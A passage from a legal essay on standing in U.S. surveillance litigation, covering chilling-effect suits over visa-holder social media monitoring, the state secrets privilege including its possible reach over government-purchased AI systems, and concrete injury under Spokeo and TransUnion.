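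The unions' lawyers replied, in a brief that EFF published, that the program directly injured members, including by depriving them of speech they have a right to receive. That argument matters because it covers citizens, who have no visas at risk but can no longer read the posts of a foreign colleague who has stopped writing. The lawyers also argued that members could sue before the government had punished any of them. They sent the judge the *First Choice* decision within a week of the ruling, and later sent two of the 2026 decisions described below.

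### What a group can count as its own harm

*Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the abortion-drug case, is an obstacle to a claim based on lost members. Several medical associations had sued alongside individual doctors, saying that the agency's decisions had forced them to spend money on studies, petitions and public education. The Supreme Court did not count this spending as an injury.

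The associations had relied on *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which a landlord had lied to Black apartment-seekers about vacancies. A housing group had standing because the lies interfered with the counseling service it already ran. In 2024 the Court compared that group to a shop that receives defective goods from a manufacturer. It called *Havens* an unusual case and declined to extend it. A fair-housing group that challenged CoreLogic's tenant-screening software later failed to establish standing of its own.

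One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether the group would still have lost something if it had done nothing in response. The medical associations would have kept their money, but a union whose members stop attending meetings is weaker whether or not it spends anything to win them back. So the unions' claim about redirected resources is doubtful by itself, but their claim about lost members resembles the Arizona churches' claim about lost attendance.

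Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled on October 1, 2026 that the unions have organizational and associational standing, and refused to dismiss the case. Femia (2026) calls the ruling the unions' first major victory in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*. The judge told the government to answer the complaint by October 16 and scheduled a conference for October 21. The Clearinghouse docket listed no later ruling as of mid-November.

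The outcome can be reconciled with *Laird* because the Army had not threatened Tatum, whereas these unions allege both threats and actual departures. *Clapper* is a more serious obstacle, because no member can show that the software examined her posts. But the lost participation has already happened, so the unions do not need to predict an interception to prove it. Automation also makes members' fear more reasonable, because software can read every visa holder's public posts, whereas in Tatum's day an agent had to attend a meeting. At this stage the unions only had to allege their losses. To survive summary judgment, they will need evidence that members left because of this program rather than, say, immigration raids.

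### Arrests as evidence

The students in *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* had stronger evidence of a threat, because the government had already arrested people like them. Stanford's student newspaper and two foreign students, suing as Jane Doe and John Doe, challenged two provisions of immigration law. One lets the Secretary of State revoke visas, and the other lets him make people deportable, on foreign-policy grounds, for lawful speech. In March 2025 the government had begun arresting noncitizens who criticized Israel. One of them, Rümeysa Öztürk, had co-written an opinion article in her university's newspaper.

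Jane Doe had belonged to a pro-Palestinian student group and had accused Israel of genocide online. After the arrests she stopped protesting, posting about the subject and wearing a keffiyeh. She was also listed on Canary Mission, a private website that names people it considers hostile to Israel. Government investigators had a list of about 5,000 names, most of them taken from that site, and three of the best-known people arrested had profiles there. Doe's listing was a public document linking her to the government's search, as the leaked Verizon order had been for the ACLU. Because she sued under a false name, she also avoided a difficulty the plaintiffs in Tatum had faced, which was that they had to claim they were afraid even though suing openly showed courage.

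The government replied that it had finished reviewing the 5,000 names and that less than 1 percent of them had led to a visa revocation. Judge Noel Wise rejected this argument in January, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio* (2026). She observed that the government had not said how many of the 5,000 were noncitizens or what opinions they had expressed. The risk could be much higher for noncitizens who had criticized Israel. If only 500 people on the list fit that description and 50 of them lost their visas, their risk would be 10 percent.

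Even a 1 percent risk of deportation might reasonably silence someone who can avoid it by saying nothing. The Ninth Circuit's test allows for this, because a plaintiff who has censored herself needs "an actual and well-founded fear" that officials will enforce the law against her. Judge Wise also relied on that circuit's view that free-speech cases tilt "dramatically toward a finding of standing." Courts elsewhere may find standing less readily.

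After a trial on written evidence, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the plaintiffs on August 28. By then the government was arguing that any future action against the plaintiffs was speculative because it had taken far fewer enforcement actions over the past year. Judge Wise asked which recent protests the government had chosen to ignore, wrote that "the silence is deafening," and answered that campuses had fallen quiet because the threats had worked.

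This reasoning is a little too convenient for plaintiffs, because both arrests and a lack of arrests would support standing. A fall in enforcement could also mean that officials had lost interest. But they could have said so, and in January the judge had noted that the government had not disavowed further action. The timing also helps the plaintiffs, because courts ordinarily judge standing as of the filing date, and they filed in August 2025, five months after the arrests began.

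The newspaper won on behalf of its members, some of whom had quit, while others had withdrawn articles or asked the paper to take them down. Judge Wise did not require the paper to name these members at the complaint stage, because Ninth Circuit precedent excuses a group from naming members when it is "relatively clear" that the policy affects at least one. That rule would help the riders' association in the transit example, which almost certainly has a flagged member but cannot identify that person.

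Judge Wise declared both provisions unconstitutional as applied to protected speech. She could not issue an injunction against the deportation provision because immigration law reserves that power to the Supreme Court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Stanford Daily Publishing Corporation v. Rubio*, the government appealed on October 18, partly over standing, and the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear the case quickly.

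### Whether winning would end the silence

Technology researchers won a similar ruling in Washington. The government had adopted a policy of denying visas to noncitizens who, in its view, help censor Americans online. In practice the policy covered private researchers who study disinformation or favor content moderation, and in December 2025 the government extended it to permanent residents. The Knight Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*, a statement by the plaintiff's lawyers, describes how the policy disrupted the work of a coalition of academics, journalists and civil-society groups.

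In *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), the coalition argued that the policy interfered with its American members' right to hear from and work with foreign colleagues. The government replied that the coalition had suffered no injury. The federal trial court in Washington disagreed on July 14. Internet Cases' *First Amendment* reports that the court found the coalition had organizational standing and was likely to succeed on its free-speech claim. The court suspended the policy while the case continues, and the Knight Institute's *CITR v. Rubio* notes that the coalition has asked the court to clarify the order.

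A year earlier, two documentary-film groups had failed in their challenge to a State Department rule that made visa applicants list their social media accounts. They said the rule discouraged foreign filmmakers from speaking freely. In a 2020 brief published by the Brennan Center, they claimed standing for one group's members, for both groups themselves and on behalf of third parties. In *Doc Society v. Rubio* (2025), the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit dismissed the case on redressability. According to Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025), the groups had not alleged that winning would repair any injury the rule had caused them.

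Redressability is a particular risk for plaintiffs who rely on other people's fear. A court that strikes a question from a form cannot make a filmmaker start posting again, and she may still worry that officials will find her accounts without asking her. In *Stanford Daily*, by contrast, both sides had accepted for the trial that the newspaper's foreign contributors would resume writing if the threats ended. A group that relies on lost speech or lost members should therefore ask some of the people who went silent or left whether they would come back, and put their answers in the complaint.

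### Threatened and secret surveillance

These cases suggest that people can challenge surveillance that officials threaten publicly but not surveillance that officials keep secret. For claims based on a chilling effect, secrecy rules out a challenge almost by definition, because people cannot fear a program they have never heard of. The program may still invade their privacy, but to sue over it they would have to find out about it and show a different injury.

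The other part is too broad, because public knowledge of a program is often not enough to establish standing. Tatum knew about the Army's files and still lost. In *American Civil Liberties Union v. National Security Agency*, lawyers, journalists and scholars challenged a wiretapping program that the government had publicly acknowledged and had reauthorized at least thirty times. Judge Taylor ruled for them in 2006, but an appeals court threw out her decision in 2007 because they could not show that the agency had intercepted their own communications. The film groups in *Doc Society* also lost, although they were challenging a published rule.

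The successful plaintiffs had evidence of more than the program's existence, such as a subpoena, a string of arrests or a drop in attendance. People who know enough to be afraid but have no such evidence, like the lawyers and journalists in *Clapper*, are in the worst position.

The law on chilling effects therefore works better against surveillance meant to intimidate people than against surveillance meant only to gather intelligence. An official has to let people know they are being watched in order to silence them, which gives them evidence, but has every reason to keep the surveillance secret if he only wants information.

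In the transit example, the rider who avoids the train out of private worry probably loses under *Laird*. The tenants' group has a good case if its attendance records show a drop after the news of the scanning and its former members say they would return. The mayor's critic has the best case, especially if police have already stopped other critics. If the city never mentions the system, the rider keeps taking the train to her meetings and the tenants' group keeps its audience, so none of them has a chilling effect to sue over, even if all are among the 5,000 flagged.

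## When the evidence is a state secret

A plaintiff who has proof that the government watched her may not be able to use it in court, because the state-secrets privilege lets the government withhold such proof. The privilege is a rule of evidence, not of standing, but a plaintiff who loses her only evidence of surveillance usually loses her standing too.

### How the privilege works

The modern rules on state secrets come from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a plane crash. On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia. The widows of three civilian observers sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused to show it even to the judge, who therefore treated the Air Force's negligence as established and ruled for the widows. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling.

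The state secrets privilege belongs to the federal government, and a private party cannot claim or waive it. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and then formally claim the privilege. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that the evidence would expose matters that should stay secret for national security. If the circumstances alone persuade the judge that there is, the judge should not insist on seeing the evidence, even in private.

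The more the plaintiff needs the evidence, the more closely the judge examines the government's claim. But once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake, no need is great enough to overcome the privilege. The Court thought the widows' need was weak because they had turned down an offer to question the three surviving crew members.

The Federation of American Scientists describes a book on the case by the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, who writes that the justices could have ruled for the widows or had the report examined in private. The report became public about 50 years later. It described missing heat shields on the engines but gave no details of the secret equipment. An appeals court still refused to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might have meant to protect information about the bomber itself.

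A successful claim of privilege can have three results. First, the court may exclude the evidence and let the case continue. The plaintiff then loses if she cannot prove her case with what is left. Second, the court may dismiss a claim that the plaintiff has enough evidence to prove, because the government cannot properly defend itself without the secret. The government then wins despite withholding evidence, whereas an ordinary defendant who did so would have to accept a weaker defense. Third, the court may dismiss the whole case, sometimes at the very start, because any further litigation would risk disclosure.

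In a criminal case, the government may have to let the defendant go if it withholds evidence he needs. In *Reynolds* the Court declined to extend this rule to civil suits, where the government can be sued only on terms it has accepted.

An older rule, the Totten bar, ends some cases before questions of evidence arise. A man said President Lincoln had hired him to spy on the Confederacy, and in *Totten v. United States* (1876) his estate sued for his pay. The Supreme Court held that no court could hear the claim, because the contract itself was secret. The rule mainly affects people who had secret agreements with the government, so it rarely applies to people who challenge surveillance.

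Standing differs from both rules because the government cannot waive it, and a judge must check it even if neither side raises it. But the government can choose whether to claim the privilege. If it claims the privilege over the only proof that it watched a plaintiff, that choice may lead the court to find that the plaintiff lacks standing.

### A charity that had read the document

The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a Muslim charity in Oregon, had unusually direct evidence of surveillance. In 2004, during an investigation of Al-Haramain's alleged links to terrorism, the Treasury Department accidentally gave the charity's lawyers a top-secret document. The charity and two of the lawyers sued in 2006, saying the document showed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had listened to their calls without a warrant.

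In 2007 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that the case could not be dismissed merely because it concerned the wiretapping program, which officials had discussed publicly. But it also held that the document was privileged, even though the plaintiffs and the judges had read it, and that the plaintiffs could not describe it from memory. Without that evidence, they could not show standing.

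The appeals court left open whether the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had replaced the privilege in such cases. The case returned to Judge Vaughn Walker, who decided that it had, but he required the plaintiffs to first show from public sources that the government had watched them. Their circumstantial evidence included a speech in which the deputy director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said the bureau had used surveillance in investigating the charity. On March 31, 2010, Walker ruled for the plaintiffs because the government had produced neither a warrant nor any evidence to rebut their case. He later awarded the two lawyers $20,400 each, plus about $2.5 million in legal fees.

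The Ninth Circuit reversed in 2012 because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the federal government unless Congress has clearly consented. Section 1810 of the Act lets the target of unlawful surveillance recover damages from "any person" who carried it out. The court held that this wording did not include the United States. Congress had consented to suits over some misuses of intercepted information, but not to suits under Section 1810 over the interception itself. The judges conceded that this might seem unfair and left any change to Congress.

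A plaintiff can still sue individual officials under Section 1810, but she has to know which ones to sue. Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had trouble with this even though the government had publicly confirmed that it watched him. Whitehurst (2026) reports in *Supreme Court won't revive ex-Trump aide's suit over secret surveillance* that Page settled with the United States for $1.25 million but lost his suit against former officials, partly because he had not sued the people who carried out the surveillance. A less famous target would be even less likely to learn their names.

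### Two cases about internet traffic

Carolyn Jewel and other AT&T customers sued the NSA in 2008, using evidence from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician. He described equipment in a San Francisco building that copied internet traffic from fiber-optic cables and sent it to a secure room. A trial judge dismissed *Jewel v. NSA* in 2010, treating the complaint as a grievance that everyone shared. The Ninth Circuit revived the case in 2011 because the customers alleged that the agency had copied their own messages.

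At summary judgment the customers needed proof, and Judge Jeffrey White found that Klein had no personal knowledge of what happened to the data inside the room. White also read the government's classified evidence in private. The circle usually depends on the judge not having the hidden facts, but White had them and concluded in 2019 that he still could not use them, because even a ruling on whether the customers had standing would endanger national security. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2021 because the customers had too little evidence of standing, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

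The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried instead to prove surveillance from the way the internet works. It challenged Upstream, a program in which the NSA searches traffic on major internet cables for messages linked to its targets. Its argument had three steps:

1. Wikimedia has more than a trillion international communications a year, spread so widely that some of them cross every cable link into the United States.
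2. The government has acknowledged monitoring at least one such link.
3. Messages travel in small packets, and the agency cannot tell whether a packet belongs to a target's message until it has copied and reassembled the traffic.

If each step is right, the agency must have copied some of Wikimedia's communications. Even if it copied only one in a billion of Wikimedia's trillion communications a year, it would copy about 1,000 a year. The government's expert objected that the agency could in theory filter out all of Wikimedia's traffic before copying anything. Such a filter would exclude all trillion communications at once, so their sheer volume doesn't rule out this possibility.

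In *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA* (2021), two of three judges on the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals found this evidence strong enough to require a trial on standing. A different pair of them then ended the case under the state secrets privilege, reasoning that the government could not defend itself without revealing how Upstream operates. Judge Motz dissented from that part, objecting that the government had offered only far-fetched hypothetical defenses. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

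The privilege can therefore defeat even a plaintiff who relies entirely on public evidence. Motz's objection is strong because a hypothetical defense is easy to invent and the plaintiff cannot test it.

### When a judge may look in private

In 1978, Congress wrote a procedure for examining secret surveillance files into Section 1806(f) of the surveillance act. If the Attorney General swears that disclosure or an open hearing would harm national security, the judge reviews the surveillance material in private, without the other side, and decides whether the surveillance was lawful. This typically happens when prosecutors want to use intercepted evidence against a defendant.

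Courts have disagreed about whether someone suing the government can use the procedure. The Fourth Circuit held in *Wikimedia* that it applies only to disputes over whether surveillance evidence is admissible. The procedure also protects only an "aggrieved person," meaning a target or someone whose communications the government intercepted. If a plaintiff must prove she is one before the judge will look at the files, she needs the evidence in those files to get them reviewed.

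The Supreme Court took up the procedure in a case about FBI surveillance at mosques. In 2006 and 2007, an FBI informant named Craig Monteilh posed as a convert to Islam in Southern California as part of Operation Flex. The FBI disclosed his role in 2009 during a prosecution. Monteilh later swore that agents told him to gather information on Muslims in general, but the FBI said the operation focused on fewer than 25 people. Yassir Fazaga and two other Muslims sued in 2011, alleging unlawful searches and religious discrimination. The trial judge dismissed almost all of their claims because of the state secrets privilege, but the Ninth Circuit held that Section 1806(f) had displaced the privilege.

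In *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act does not limit the state secrets privilege. The justices reasoned that Congress would have to use clear language to limit the privilege, and the act does not mention it. Also, a judge applying Section 1806(f) of the act decides whether surveillance was lawful, while a judge reviewing a privilege claim decides whether disclosure would harm national security, even if the surveillance was illegal.

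The Court did not decide whether plaintiffs like Fazaga can use Section 1806(f), whether the evidence was privileged, or whether the trial judge was right to dismiss the claims. In theory, a judge can still review files under that section when the government does not claim the privilege. The Congressional Research Service (2022) found it unclear when that would happen, because the sworn statement that triggers private review is nearly identical to the one that supports a claim of privilege. The ruling also rejected the theory that Walker had relied on to decide the Al-Haramain case.

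### Fazaga after 2022

The Ninth Circuit took a different approach in *Fazaga v. FBI* in December 2024. In Judge Berzon's opinion (2024), the court accepted that the government had properly claimed the privilege. But it held that losing a defense justifies dismissal only if the secret evidence would actually prove that defense, and it told the trial judge to check this in private. That rule would have resolved Motz's objection in *Wikimedia*.

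The Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, its request for Supreme Court review, objected that privileged information must leave the case entirely, so a judge cannot use it to decide who is right, even in private. The language of *Reynolds* supports this view. But a judge who dismisses a case because the secrets might contain a defense also lets the secrets determine the outcome, without checking whether the defense is real. The judge who dismissed Fazaga's claims had already read detailed classified statements. Reading a little more would have added little risk compared with the harm of ending a valid claim.

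In 2025 Monteilh took back much of his account, saying that his sworn statements were 50 to 60 percent "lies" or "half truths" and that the operation had followed specific evidence. On April 6, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court vacated the Ninth Circuit's ruling and sent the case back to the trial court for reconsideration in light of "recent factual developments." The justices did not rule on the government's legal argument. Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case* (2026) notes that the government considered Monteilh's testimony essential to the claim that the FBI had chosen people solely because of their religion.

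Judge David Carter, who now has the case, met Monteilh privately in September to deal with state-secrets issues before Monteilh testified, according to *Former FBI Informant to Testify in Mosque Surveillance Suit* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers said that the government had recently handed over video of Monteilh walking through mosques. The video would help most with the claims about searches, because it shows what he recorded whether or not he is honest, but it cannot show why the FBI sent him. Carter also asked Monteilh for all his notes and scheduled another hearing for October 6, by which time the lawsuit was 15 years old, according to *Fed Judge Seeks More Info on Mosque Surveillance Suit* (2026).

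### Secrets that everybody knows

The day before it decided *Fazaga*, the Court ruled on secrets that had already leaked. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted testimony from two former contractors of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had found that the CIA tortured him there, and a former Polish official had said that Poland cooperated. But neither the CIA nor the Polish government had confirmed it.

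In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Husayn* (2022), usually called *Zubaydah*, the majority held that a fact can remain privileged after unofficial sources have made it public. Foreign intelligence services cooperate with the CIA on the understanding that it will not confirm their role, so confirmation could do damage that press reports had not. Zubaydah also had little need for the location of the CIA site, because he mainly wanted to know what had happened there. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, wrote of ending the suit that "we should not pretend it will safeguard any secret." Justice Kagan agreed that the location was privileged but would have let the questioning continue without it.

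The decision limits how much a leak can help people under surveillance. The leaked Verizon order established the ACLU's standing in 2015, but the government had acknowledged that the order was genuine. If officials refuse to confirm a leaked document, they can now argue that any evidence confirming it is privileged. A plaintiff would then have to prove the document genuine some other way.

### Why the government will not say who is a target

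In *Fazaga*, the Attorney General claimed the state secrets privilege over, among other things, whether any particular person was the subject of a counterterrorism investigation. There is a serious argument for refusing even to deny that someone is a subject. A person who learns that he is a target can change phones and warn his friends, and if he learns that he is not, he knows that his precautions are working. If officials reassured everyone they were not watching, anyone who received no reassurance could infer that he was being watched.

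The majority in *Clapper* objected to having the government tell the judge in private whether it was watching a plaintiff, because the ruling itself would reveal the answer. Suppose 20 members of a terrorist network each sue, and the courts dismiss 18 of the cases because nobody was watching those people but let two continue. The network would then know which two members the government has found, without seeing any documents.

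The argument is much weaker for programs that watch everybody. Once the public knows that an agency copies all the traffic on a cable, a terrorist can't learn whom the agency suspects from confirmation that it copied one customer's email. The government may still want to hide which cables it taps and how it filters the traffic, as it did in *Wikimedia*, but those secrets concern methods and may be easier to separate from the question of who has standing.

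The need for secrecy also fades over time. Operation Flex ended almost two decades ago, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit thought some of the information about it might no longer need protection.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. In 2005 police at San Francisco's airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, because she was on the no-fly list. The government invoked the state secrets privilege during her lawsuit. After a trial, a judge found in 2014 that an FBI agent had put her on the list by filling in a form incorrectly. She had standing because officers had stopped her in public. If the same mistake had put her on a list used only for monitoring, she would never have found out.

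Judges do not seem to have become more willing to accept claims of privilege. A 2013 study by Daniel Cassman, cited by Law360, found that in cases involving the government, courts had approved such claims at about the same rate after September 11, 2001, as before. But the number of approved claims has risen.

### Proposals for reform

The State Secrets Protection Act, which senators introduced in 2008 but Congress did not pass, would have required judges to examine the disputed evidence themselves. It would also have required the government to supply a version without the secrets where possible, as it does in some criminal cases. Congress could also amend Section 1806(f) to say that it overrides the privilege. The lack of clear language to that effect was one of the Court's main reasons for ruling in *Fazaga* that it does not.

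Such a law might face a constitutional challenge. The government argues that the privilege derives partly from the President's constitutional powers, which Congress could not simply remove. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Access to Justice* describes the group's contrary argument that the privilege is ordinary common law created by judges. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

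The Justice Department also has an internal policy on when to claim the privilege. It reviewed its claim in *Fazaga* under that policy in 2022 and again for its 2025 petition, and kept the claim both times. An internal review may stop some careless claims, but the department is checking its own position in a case it wants to win.

A law that only gave judges access to the files would not have helped Al-Haramain, whose case failed on sovereign immunity, or anyone who had to prove surveillance before a judge would review the files. Congress would also have to waive the United States' immunity from these suits and let plaintiffs obtain review by making plausible allegations. Even then, a federal judge could rule on a program's legality only for a plaintiff with standing, so a ruling in her favor would reveal that the government had watched her. Private review is therefore better suited to bulk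 programs than to programs that target individuals.

### AI systems bought from a company

The Supreme Court has not decided how the privilege applies to an AI system that an agency buys from a company and uses for intelligence or immigration enforcement. The rest of this section is inference from the cases above.

The company could not claim the privilege itself. It could claim trade secret protection for its software, but that protection is separate and weaker. But suing the company instead of the agency would not avoid the privilege, because the government can intervene to assert it, as it did when Zubaydah sought testimony from the contractors. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* explains that the Court held that statements by former contractors can amount to official confirmation.

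The two contractors had worked directly for the CIA and played a central part in the events, so that reasoning fits a company whose engineers run the system inside the agency. It fits less well if the company sold a general-purpose model and does not know how the agency uses it. Its employees could probably testify about the model's training and error rate without confirming anything about a target.

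The strength of the government's secrecy claim would also depend on the system's purpose. The claim would be strong for software that chooses intelligence targets. For immigration enforcement, a department head would have to show that disclosure would harm national security, and showing that it would make deportations harder should not be enough. Finding people who have overstayed their visas is ordinary law enforcement. Officials who revoke visas on foreign-policy grounds could make a better argument, especially if the software draws on intelligence files. But they could hardly claim that a system is secret after announcing it, and they have announced parts of the social media monitoring that the unions are challenging.

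If one system serves both purposes, a judge should try to separate the privileged evidence from the rest. A list of targets may be privileged even if the error rate for visa holders is not. The government might reply that disclosing error rates would help foreign agents avoid detection. It is plausible that disclosing the specific signs the software looks for would help them, but less plausible that a single overall error rate would.

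Automated flags would also make the dispute over lost defenses more important. In *Fazaga*, the government said it needed secret evidence to show it had proper grounds for its investigations. If software flags a person and no official can explain why, there may be no such grounds to reveal. A court that accepts hypothetical defenses would dismiss the person's case anyway, while a court that followed the Ninth Circuit's vacated 2024 approach would examine the evidence to see whether the grounds existed.

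The city in the transit example could not assert the privilege itself. But if its cameras compared riders' faces with a federal terrorism watchlist, the Justice Department could intervene and assert the privilege over the list. The 5,000 riders the system flagged could then lose their only proof that it had done so. A claim over the scan itself would be the easiest to sustain, because a rider doesn't need to know who is on the list to prove that the cameras scanned her.

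## Whether a hidden record or score is a real injury

A plaintiff who proves that a secret file on her exists may still lose, because a file that nobody has used may not be a concrete injury. In the two main Supreme Court cases on this question, the plaintiffs used the Fair Credit Reporting Act to sue companies that had compiled false information about them. This 1970 law requires companies that sell reports on consumers to follow reasonable procedures to keep the reports accurate. If a company willfully breaks the law, the consumer can claim either her actual losses or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000.

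### A broken law without a harm

Spokeo runs a website that searches many databases and compiles profiles of people. Thomas Robins found that his profile described a fairly wealthy married man in his fifties with children, a job and a graduate degree. Robins said none of this was true. He was looking for work, and he argued that the profile made him seem overqualified and likely to expect too high a salary.

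An appeals court let Robins sue Spokeo because the company had allegedly violated his own statutory rights, not just other people's, and because his interest in his credit information was individual. In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), Justice Alito wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that these reasons showed the injury was particularized, but not that it was concrete.

Alito accepted that an intangible harm can be concrete, and said judges should consider history and the views of Congress when deciding whether it is. But Congress cannot turn every violation into an injury by giving people a right to sue, so Robins could not rely on a "bare procedural violation" without concrete harm. Alito gave the example of a company that passes on an incorrect zip code, which he thought could hardly hurt anyone by itself. In an automated system it might, if software uses the zip code to set the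 price of insurance. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Robins had standing. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Robins had already said enough by describing the damage to his job prospects.

### The terrorist alerts

In 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, began selling businesses a service that compared their customers' names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If the names matched, TransUnion put an alert on the customer's credit report. It did not compare birth dates or middle initials. In one early case it matched Sandra Cortez with a Sandra Cortes Quintero who was 27 years younger. Cortez sued, and the jury added a handwritten note to its verdict urging the company to overhaul its practices. TransUnion began requiring an exact match of first and last names and calling the result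 a "potential match," but it still ignored birth dates.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check, told him he was on a "terrorist list," and refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car in her own name. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, and the company sent him a copy that left out the alert. It then sent a second letter that disclosed the potential match but did not include the summary of his rights that the law requires. He canceled a trip to Mexico and later sued on behalf of everyone who had received a similar letter over about seven months.

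The class had 8,185 members. Both sides agreed that during those seven months TransUnion had sent potential creditors reports on 1,853 of them but not on the other 6,332. A jury awarded each member $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), five U.S. Supreme Court justices held that only the 1,853 class members whose reports had gone to businesses had standing to claim damages over the inaccurate files. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a plaintiff's harm must have a "close relationship" to one that American courts have traditionally recognized. He reasoned that being called a potential terrorist in a report to a business resembles defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was misleading but not strictly false, and Kavanaugh answered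 that the harm need not be identical to the traditional one.

For the other 6,332, he compared the alert to an insulting letter that its author leaves in her desk drawer. A defamatory statement harms a person's reputation only if somebody else learns of it.

These class members also argued that TransUnion could have sent their alerts at any time. Kavanaugh replied that someone facing a substantial and imminent risk of harm can seek an injunction to prevent it, but that the risk alone does not support a claim for damages. He gave the example of a woman driving home a quarter mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she gets home safely, she has nothing to sue over. The Court left open whether distress at learning of a risk could be an injury.

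Every class member except Ramirez also lost the claims over the two letters. The majority treated the omissions as errors of format because the class members had eventually received the information, and it found no evidence that anyone but Ramirez had opened the letters. It also rejected the government's argument that the class had suffered an informational injury, since the plaintiffs had shown no harmful effects from the way the information arrived. Requiring plaintiffs to show such effects matters for laws that rely on notice, as later disputes over withheld information show.

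### The majority's premises and the objections

The argument against the 6,332 has five premises:

1. Federal courts can hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has given others a right to sue.
2. An intangible harm created by statute is concrete only if it closely resembles a traditional one.
3. The closest traditional harm to a false alert is defamation, which requires someone else to learn of the statement.
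4. The plaintiffs did not prove that anyone else had learned of these alerts.
5. The risk that someone might learn of them does not support a claim for damages.

Kavanaugh defended the concrete-harm requirement partly by appealing to the President's power to enforce the law. He argued that if unharmed people could sue over any violation, private lawyers who answer to no voters would decide how aggressively to enforce federal statutes. As an example, he imagined a law that gave all Americans a right to clean air and let them collect $100 from any business that broke a pollution law anywhere in the country.

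In a separate opinion in *Spokeo*, Justice Thomas distinguished duties owed to the whole community from duties owed to one person. For example, a landowner could traditionally sue a trespasser who did no damage, and such a suit does not interfere with the President's work. In his later *TransUnion* dissent, which three other justices joined, Thomas argued that the duty to keep a file accurate is owed to the person it describes.

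Another problem with the enforcement argument is that it applies equally to the 1,853 people the Court allowed to sue. They were enforcing the same federal law against the same company, and the President had no more control over their lawsuit. Kavanaugh accepted such suits as necessary to decide an actual case, but whether the 6,332 had an actual case was the point in dispute. His clean-air example is a better argument, because Congress could word almost any public duty as a duty to each individual. But a false terrorist alert about a named person is very different from pollution on the other side of the country.

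Thomas also disputed the majority's history. The first Congress let copyright holders collect damages without proving they had lost money, and in 1813 Justice Story wrote that "every violation of a right imports some damage." The majority replied that Congress rarely let unharmed people sue before the twentieth century. That reply is fair for suits to enforce public duties but less convincing for suits over personal rights, which were Thomas's subject.

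The comparison with a letter in a drawer is the weakest part of the opinion. TransUnion's business was selling credit reports, and Justice Kagan asked in her dissent why it was speculative to think the company would sell one. A closer comparison would be a letter left with a clerk who mails a copy to any business that pays for it.

Other people may also have learned of the alerts. TransUnion's employees had access to the files, and outside companies printed and mailed the letters. Thomas cited old cases in which dictating a libel to a stenographer or handing it to a telegraph company counted as publishing it. The majority said the plaintiffs had raised this argument too late, and added in a footnote that they would in any case need evidence that someone had "actually read and not merely processed" the information.

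As for risk, Thomas noted that TransUnion had sent out the reports of nearly a quarter of the class in only seven months. The class sought damages for 46 months. If reports had gone out at the same rate in the other 39, TransUnion would have sent reports on about 76 percent of the 6,332. People tend to ask for their credit files when they are about to borrow, so the rate was probably lower in the other months, but even at half the rate the figure would be about 51 percent. Kavanaugh called this a serious argument but rejected it because the plaintiffs' lawyers could have contacted the class members and tried to prove that particular reports had gone out.

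The example of the reckless driver is also misleading for an opaque system. A driver knows when a car has hit her, but a loan applicant rejected because of a secret alert may never learn the reason, so waiting to see whether the harm happens does not help her. Kavanaugh counted the plaintiffs' ignorance against them, observing that many would first learn of their supposed injury when a check arrived. Their ignorance is a good reason to reject a claim for distress, but it does little to show that the alert did no damage.

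Thomas would have let Congress create standing whenever it gives people a personal right. Kagan would have gone almost as far, allowing any suit Congress had authorized if Congress could reasonably have thought the suit would help compensate for a harm or prevent one. Her approach fits the case better than the majority's, since Congress had good reason to think that false credit files would eventually reach lenders. But the majority's rule is the law in federal court.

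### Recordings of a website visit

Lower courts have disagreed about how closely a modern harm must match an old one. Some ask whether the plaintiff can satisfy each element of a traditional claim, and others ask only whether she suffered the same kind of harm.

Ashley Popa sued over Microsoft's Clarity software, which records how visitors use a website, including their mouse movements, clicks and typing, so that the site's owner can replay the visit. When Popa browsed a pet-supply store's website, Clarity allegedly recorded the products she looked at and the address she typed, though it hid her street number and zip code. She relied on a Pennsylvania wiretapping law and on intrusion upon seclusion, the traditional claim for highly offensive prying into someone's private life.

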